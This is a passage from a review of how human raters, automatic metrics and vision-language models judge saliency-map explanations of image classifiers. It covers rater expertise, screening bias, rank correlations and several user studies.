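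Participants' own markings show more clearly what they didn't know. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many marked the women holding Christ's head and feet as the Virgin Mary, although she is the woman with his body in her lap. In a painting of a goldsmith's shop, people asked to find the girdle usually chose a woman's belt and overlooked the red wedding girdle hanging over the counter. Participants then ranked the maps by how well they matched these markings, so someone who had marked the wrong woman as Mary would rank a map higher if it highlighted the same woman.

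Participants agreed closely on where the snake was in a picture of Adam and Eve and where the flowers were under Monet's bridge, but much less on which parts of a painting of a musician looked "lustful". Finding a snake takes no training in art history, and specialists might also disagree about what looks "lustful".

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with a model's suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time, and answered whether the condition was present. The suggestion came with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, both, or neither, for 20 X-rays in each case.

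Three specialist radiologists had checked every suggestion and rated the clinical correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7. The researchers could therefore separate four situations:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing | Misleading |
| **Right advice** | Confusing | Convincing |

The "confusing" cases, in which the advice was right but the explanation was poor, are the closest to problematic correct predictions. In these cases, participants with written explanations were 6.6 percentage points more accurate than those with saliency maps, because people who saw a poor map rejected the correct diagnosis more often than people who read poor text. Across the confusing and misleading cases, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Some of the study's differences were no longer significant after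 the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Rejecting a diagnosis because the map looks wrong may be sensible in a clinic, but in a study of problematic predictions it confuses whether the label is correct with whether the model had a good reason for it. Kayser and colleagues did not ask whether the model had reached a right answer for a bad reason, so their results don't show how well clinicians recognise such cases. Their correctness score also measures a map's clinical content rather than its faithfulness to the network, so a low score could come from a flaw in Grad-CAM rather than in the network.

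Participants' medical training did not stop written explanations from misleading them. When the model's advice was wrong but the written explanation was relatively correct, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation. Specialists also disagree with each other. The three radiologists' pairwise kappas on whether a condition was present were only 0.45 to 0.50, even after the researchers removed cases where one radiologist rated the condition "definitely present" and another "not present".

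### A good decision for an irrelevant reason

A study from Dresden shows how novices combine a decision and its reason in one score. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people railway scenes that a simulated AI had classified as dangerous or not dangerous. Beside each scene were five snippets from other pictures, which supposedly showed what the AI had seen in it. For a scene with a person walking on the tracks, the snippets could be:

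- *precise*: people walking on tracks
- *generalised*: people doing various things on tracks
- *wrong action*: people standing on tracks
- *wrong relation*: people walking, but not always on tracks
- *irrelevant*: people in blue jeans

Participants said whether the decision was correct and rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100:

| Snippets | All scenes | AI answered "dangerous", participant agreed | AI answered "dangerous", participant disagreed |
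|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 62.8 | 90.8 | 40.7 |
| Generalised | 54.8 | 78.5 | 38.5 |
| Wrong action | 56.6 | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| Wrong relation | 39.9 | 65.9 | 21.7 |
| Irrelevant | 31.9 | 44.3 | 18.3 |

Müller had expected people to value generalisation, since a person on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing. Instead, they rated generalised snippets about the same as snippets that consistently showed the wrong action. They may not have noticed the actions, which they mentioned in only 39% of their descriptions. Or they may have thought the AI's job was to find the most similar pictures, in which case any variety would look like a fault.

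When participants agreed that a scene was dangerous, they rated the AI more than 40 points lower if its reasons were irrelevant. But an AI that seemed to have reached that answer from a pair of blue jeans still got 44.3, slightly more than one with perfect snippets and a decision they thought was wrong. The instructions let participants weigh the decision and the snippets as they liked. Raters who are asked for one overall score will therefore give many problematic correct predictions a middling grade.

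Professionals might answer differently. Müller notes that train drivers habitually consider people's actions, body language and apparent intentions when judging danger, while these novices gave them little weight. A driver might therefore object to the generalised snippets because the action matters. The label "less relevant feature" would then reflect the researcher's view of the task rather than the profession's.

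### Instructions, practice and qualification tests

Instructions can teach people to read a heatmap in a few minutes and tell them that classifiers sometimes rely on backgrounds, but they can't give people an ornithologist's knowledge of birds. Borowski and colleagues explained the task to each participant in person and replaced the technical terms for lay people. For example, they described pictures that strongly activated a feature map as the "favorite images" of a "computer program".

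Instructions also affect the standard raters use. Zhao and colleagues told participants that a good map should largely cover the object, stay largely within it, and include its most characteristic parts. These rules suit a study of how well maps match objects, but in a study of problematic predictions they would lead raters to raise false alarms when a map marks only a horse's ear.

Examples help raters use a standard consistently. In early trials, Zhao's group showed one version of a map at a time. Answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order, so the final design showed nine versions together. Practice items that range from clearly sound to clearly faulty could serve the same purpose.

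Borowski's participants learned after every answer whether they were right, and lay people in particular said this helped them find new strategies. The feedback was legitimate because the network's activations determine which photograph is correct. When raters are asked "Is this prediction problematic?" about ordinary photographs, they can only learn from feedback what the researchers think.

Qualification tests raise the same difficulty. Participants in Zhao's study first had to pass four trials with maps that the researchers considered unambiguous. This is a reasonable way to check that people understand the task, but the researchers did not measure how it changed the results. If a test includes debatable items, it selects raters who share the researchers' opinions.

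Suppose 60% of applicants think a hurdle is fair evidence for a horse, while 40% think it is not, and the researchers agree with the 40%. Their screening test has three easy items, on which both groups do equally well, and one saliency map that highlights a hurdle. If people answer the hurdle item according to their own view 90% of the time, then out of every 100 applicants, 36 from the stricter group (0.9 × 40) and 6 from the more lenient group (0.1 × 60) pass, minus a few from each who fail the easy items. People with the stricter view now make up about 86% of the panel, compared with 40% of applicants. The raters will agree with each other and with the researchers far more than the original applicants would have, and a reader who sees only the final agreement may mistake it for independent confirmation.

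An answer key from outside the project avoids this. Kayser and colleagues screened applicants with three X-rays that matched the medical student curriculum of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists. Of the 223 people who completed the form, 85 took part. For saliency maps, planted artefacts can provide such a key, at least for what the network relied on.

### Students from one's own course or laboratory

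Researchers often recruit their own students, who are easy to reach and can get instructions in person. But these students may have heard in a lecture which method is expected to do best, and may worry about disappointing someone who marks their exams. They have also learned the same examples of bad reasoning from the same teacher, so their agreement could reflect the course, and adding more classmates would not reveal this. Members of the researcher's own laboratory are even less independent of the researcher.

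A university-wide pool weakens these ties. Müller recruited through one and offered course credit or €10 an hour. If a researcher has to use a class, a colleague can run the sessions, keep the answers anonymous and make sure grades don't depend on taking part.

Readers can infer little about what raters know from the word "student". The art history study recruited from the student populations of two universities, but its participants were 42 years old on average and only 55% were students. In the husky and wolf experiment, by contrast, every participant had taken a graduate course in machine learning. A report should state separately what raters know about the objects, about machine learning and about heatmaps.

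Different kinds of experience with AI may affect raters' responses in opposite ways. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people with visualisations of how a model works. The explanations increased trust more among people who used AI often than among those who rarely did, but people who had used explanation tools before seemed to gain less trust than those who hadn't. Computer science students probably have a lot of both kinds of experience, so their average response could differ from the public's in either direction.

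Results from a class of students carry over best when the question is factual and the objects are familiar, such as whether a saliency map marks the horse or the fence. They carry over less well when the question is whether relying on the fence is acceptable, because the answer depends on what raters have learned to regard as a fault. A researcher can check this by giving some of the items to people from the group that will use the classifier, then reporting the size of the difference between the groups with its margin of error. If students flag 30% of the predictions and users flag 20%, and the margin on that difference is 12 points either way, the difference is not significant, but students could still be flagging twice as many predictions as users do.

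## Do the ratings agree with automatic metrics and with what people can do?

Students, crowd workers and experts can rate a few thousand predictions at most, while a classifier in use may make millions. An automatic metric that matched their judgements could assess the rest. To test a metric, researchers calculate its score for every item people have rated and measure how closely the scores follow the ratings.

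### Rank correlation and the ROC curve

For graded ratings, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks the items by the metric, then by their average rating. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and none of the $n$ items tie, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a metric ranks five predictions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from least to most suspicious, and raters rank the same predictions 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four ranks differ by one, so $\rho$ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Many studies instead report Pearson's $r$, which uses the scores rather than their ranks and measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line.

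For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve shows how the metric's hit rate and false-alarm rate change as its threshold moves, treating the raters' verdicts as correct. The AUC is the chance that a random prediction that raters called problematic scores higher than a random one they accepted. Suppose raters object to two predictions with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and accept three with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The metric puts five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers still have to choose a sensible threshold even when the AUC is high.

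### Noisy ratings hold every metric back

Unreliable ratings can cause a low correlation, because even a perfect metric correlates with average ratings of reliability $R$ at only about $\sqrt{R}$. With a reliability of 0.38, that ceiling is about 0.62.

Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R}$ estimates the correlation without the noise. A metric that correlated with those averages at 0.43 would correlate at about 0.43 / 0.62 = 0.70 with the verdicts of a very large panel. The correction removes only random error, so any bias the raters share remains.

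The limit can be even tighter for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a metric scores every problematic prediction higher than every sound one, and raters judge 80% of each kind correctly. The metric's AUC against the raters' verdicts is 0.80 if half of the predictions are problematic, but only 0.58 if one in twenty is, because 190 of every 230 predictions that raters call problematic are then sound. A researcher who saw only the 0.58 would probably discard the metric, even though the raters made all the errors.

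### Comparing a map with a marked region

Many metrics need somebody to mark the object in each picture first, with a box or an outline. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, define three scores from the marked pixels $G$ and the pixels $S$ that the saliency map highlights:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \qquad \text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

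Gao and colleagues measured overlap with IoU, short for "intersection over union". If an object covers 40 cells, and the map highlights 20 cells of which 15 lie on the object, IoU is 15/45 = 0.33, ground truth coverage is 15/40 = 0.38 and saliency coverage is 15/20 = 0.75. Most maps have graded values, so the researcher must first choose a cut-off for "highlighted", such as one standard deviation above the map's mean.

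The three scores pick out different kinds of correct prediction:

| Score | What the map highlights | Example from Boggust and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All three are zero | Only the surroundings | The tracks around an electric locomotive |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | The object and its surroundings | A cab and the street |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Part of the object | A dog's face |
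| High IoU | The object, almost exactly | |

Saliency coverage is the most useful of the three for finding problematic correct predictions. A map that highlights only a dog's face has a low IoU, but recognising a dog by its face is not a problem.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average such scores over a whole data set to evaluate a network. They use IoU and the Pointing Game, which checks whether the single most important pixel lies in the marked region. In one test they added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. For one network the colour matched the digit, and for the other it was random:

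| Training pictures | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Peak on the digit | Peak in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

The score identified the faulty network without anyone specifying the square in the software. This works only if the maps are faithful. Clark and colleagues found maps that highlighted a watermark even for networks that did not rely on it, and the score would wrongly penalise those networks.

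The score also depends on who marks the region and how. In a second test, Bang and colleagues trained networks to recognise smiles and marked the mouth. One network learned from photographs in which hair colour predicted the answer almost perfectly, and its maps never peaked on the mouth. But the maps of a network trained on balanced photographs peaked there only 26.3% of the time. Cheeks and eyes also show a smile, so many of the other 73.7% may be sound. Three networks trained on the balanced photographs had almost equal accuracy, yet their maps peaked on the mouth in 84%, 0.2% and 39% of pictures. The second network's maps peaked mostly on the nose.

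Scores from different saliency methods aren't comparable either. Across 195 ImageNet networks, average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM for the 150 networks it could explain. No score of this kind can detect that a network relies on the wrong feature inside the marked region. Bang and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises apples only by their red colour.

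### What raters reward and overlook

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared scores like these with people's ratings. They scored Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs against two kinds of region. The first was an exact outline of the animal, and every pixel inside it counted equally. For the second, ten crowd workers each circled the parts that best represented the animal, and parts that more workers circled, often the face, counted for more.

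Another 200 crowd workers rated "how good" the AI was at explaining the object on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rated 14 maps, the first four only for practice, which leaves about 20 ratings per map. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the scores based on the circled parts and 0.27 with those based on the outline, so the scores account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings (the squared correlations). Noise could explain much of the rest if the average ratings were unreliable, but not if their reliability was 0.8, because the highest possible correlation would then be about 0.89.

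Mohseni and colleagues found signs of three biases:

- No map received a rating below 3, although several scored under 0.3 against both kinds of region.
- Raters gave lower ratings to maps from LIME, which have jagged patches, than to Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the difference did not match the scores.
- Raters seemed to mind highlighted background less than missing parts of the animal.

The first may reflect a flaw in the metric, because those maps highlighted one animal in a picture of several, and one cat is enough to justify the answer "cat".

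The third is more serious for studies of problematic predictions, because highlighted background is the main thing raters are supposed to notice. Zhao's participants were also more forgiving of maps that spilled past the object than of maps that covered too little of it. The statistical evidence from Mohseni's group is less clear. The line relating error to rating was flatter for background errors (a slope of −0.12 against −0.31), but it would also be flatter if background errors varied less from map to map.

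Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, found an even weaker match between ratings and automatic metrics, though they studied counterfactual explanations rather than saliency maps. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led the model to a different answer. For example, the model would have classed a mushroom as edible if its smell had been different. 167 people rated 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on five qualities, including plausibility and satisfaction. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

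Of seven common metrics, only one correlated noticeably with the combined ratings, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1. Some of these six metrics correlated positively with the ratings in one data set and negatively in another. For instance, more varied feature changes went with lower scores for mushrooms and higher scores for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. The form scored "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4, so that conclusion is right only if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis. Either way, the metric's relation to the ratings depends on the data set. A saliency metric that matches people's verdicts on horses may likewise fail on birds.

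Combinations of metrics did not predict the ratings well. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model. On average, four of the five predicted the ratings worse than guessing the mean, and the fifth often failed to reach a solution. However, with 25 or 30 explanations per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, and the average ratings were only modestly reliable.

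### What people can do with the maps

Researchers can give people a task with a right answer instead of asking for their opinion. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 crowd workers whether a classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. One group saw maps from software that outlines the most striking object in a picture without using the classifier. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of the wrong labels were for pictures the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier.

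| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the two methods that explain the classifier and the map that does not depend on it did not differ significantly in how much they helped. Eleven machine learning experts also did better with similar pictures (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%), although each group had only five or six people.

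Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people did better on pictures whose maps matched the marked object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three metrics, including IoU and the Pointing Game, had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures probably understate the relation, because only about two people judged each picture with each kind of map. If one answer had a reliability of 0.2, the average of two would have a reliability of 0.33, and even a perfect metric could not have a correlation above 0.58 with that average. The test also covered only correctly labelled pictures, where people can give the right answer by recognising the object, and they often did so when the map barely touched it. Their success therefore doesn't show whether they noticed anything odd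 about the classifier's reason.

Asking people to predict the classifier's answers makes recognition less useful. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, first reported the project with 1,150 crowd workers that reused the husky and wolf idea. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, usually with maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. They did this three times. About 30 people used each of six saliency methods in each of three tasks:

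- *Huskies and wolves.* The classifier relied on the background. By the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps.
- *Leaves of two plant families.* Plain gradient maps, among the least useful for huskies, were now among the best. They raised accuracy by about 13% relative to having no maps.
- *Kit foxes and red foxes.* None of the six methods helped.

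Colin and colleagues also measured faithfulness by hiding the pixels that each map ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's score fell. The more faithful methods were not more useful, and in the two tasks where maps helped, some of the most faithful methods were the least useful. With only six methods per task, this is weak evidence of a negative relation, but the results don't support choosing a method for raters by its faithfulness score alone.

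Their preferred explanation for the foxes is that a map shows which parts of the image influenced the classifier, but not which properties of those parts did. If maps for both species highlight the ears, a person still has to work out which property of the ears mattered. The husky task suits saliency maps because snow is a large, obvious cue with a name. Raters would have much more trouble if a prediction were problematic because of a subtle texture on the object itself.

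### Do people understand the explanations they like?

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) collected opinions, task results and metric scores in one experiment. They assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three pictures with their maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six more pictures it would label correctly.

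| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score, out of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The differences in satisfaction and trust were not significant. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than both other methods and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the automatic metrics. Which method came out ahead, if any, therefore depended on the measure. Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and because no group worked without maps, the experiment can't show whether any of the methods helped.

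Some metrics predicted people's errors in the expected direction. With both Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, estimates were better for classes where more of the map fell inside a box around the object. Other metrics showed the opposite of what was expected. In the LIME group, for example, higher scores on one faithfulness metric went with worse estimates. None of these results is secure, because each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. A few unusual classes could have produced the associations.

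Equal average satisfaction also doesn't show whether the satisfied people were the ones who understood. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports an experiment that could test this, using line charts instead of images. The researchers simulated an AI that sorted charts into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size surrounded it, so people needed the heatmap to find the right stretch. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted area sideways until it overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55%.

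The 200 participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. They were right 69.0% of the time with fully correct heatmaps (100% overlap), 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance. The researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55% overlap, probably because accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing.

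People's sense of understanding fell much less. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, although these groups predicted little better than chance. Five ratings of the explanations, including this one, correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but most of the correlations in the other groups were close to zero. Ratings were therefore least informative about understanding when the explanations were faulty, and researchers in an ordinary study don't know which explanations are faulty.

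People can also predict a model's answers well without knowing the reasons for them. Of the 23 people with fully correct heatmaps who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, only 12 could describe the peaks or valleys that decided them. Researchers using a saliency study to test whether people have found a bad reason should ask them to name it, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow.

### Vision-language models as raters

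A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so a researcher can give it the raters' form and collect thousands of judgments cheaply. Two recent comparisons of such models with people show what to look for, though neither involved saliency maps.

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had models label pictures and explain their answers in text. Another model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Three researchers also scored a sample of 192 explanations, with two of them scoring each one. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the average of the two researchers' scores ranged from 0.74, for whether the text mentioned everything important in the picture, to 0.23, for whether it counted things correctly. It exceeded 0.60 for six of the nine qualities.

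The researchers chose not to analyse how well people agreed with each other, because each pair had scored a different mix of explanations. Without that figure, 0.23 could mean that the model scored badly or that the two people did. The correlation for conciseness was only 0.50, even though the model and the people differed by just 0.2 points on average, because nearly every explanation was concise and there was little variation to rank. The people also saw a green or red mark showing whether each label was right, but the model's instructions included no such mark.

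In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026), a model scored how well generated images matched a description, using a three-point scale, and four people independently scored 168 of the same images. The average kappa between pairs of people, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.53. The model's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

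This is the right comparison. The model's kappa with the majority verdict was higher, at 0.73, but a majority is less noisy than one person, so that figure is not comparable with the 0.53. To compare a model with a panel's average, a researcher should also compare each person with the average of the others.

A model can agree with individuals as well as another person would and still get a study's main result wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model rated images made from a short reference description 0.24 points higher than images made from the generator's own reasoning. Two people who judged images for 40 of the prompts found a difference of 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11. Xu and colleagues therefore claimed only that the two kinds of image were equally good. A saliency study should also have people repeat its most important comparison.

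Agreement between a vision-language model and people doesn't reveal errors that they share. Given an image of a horse with its head highlighted, the model can recognise the horse and rate the highlight as plausible, as a person would, but it can't tell from the overlay whether the map is faithful. If its training rewarded answers that people liked, it may also have picked up their tolerance for highlighted background. These risks are likely but haven't been measured. Planted artefacts would test for them, because the correct answers would then come from the network rather than from human opinion.

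### When the metric and the raters disagree

Researchers often treat the ratings as the truth and any disagreement as the metric's error. The studies above give reasons to doubt both:

| | Raters accept | Raters object |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric flags** | Raters may have overlooked the background, or the background may be fair evidence | Both may be right, or the map may show something the network did not use |
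| **Metric passes** | Both may be right, or both may have missed a cue that the map does not show | Raters may have seen a bad cue inside the marked region, or disliked a map that covers only part of the object |

Adjusting the metric until it matches the ratings would remove the disagreements, but it would also build the raters' biases into the metric. A better test is to edit the disputed pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Editing can show what the network relied on, but not whether relying on it is acceptable.

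Suppose the metric and the raters agree on 160 of 200 predictions, and that image edits support the raters on 25 of the other 40 and the metric on 15. The raters were then right on ten more predictions than the metric, or 5 percentage points more often. The 160 predictions they agree on don't affect this difference, because on each one they are either both right or both wrong.

But the accuracy of each depends mostly on the 160 predictions on which the raters and the metric agree. If their shared verdict is right for 90% of these, the raters are correct on 169 of the 200 predictions and the metric on 159. If it is right for only 60%, they are correct on 121 and 111. Both start from the same saliency map and so can make many of the same errors, so a researcher should also edit a random sample of the pictures on which they agree.
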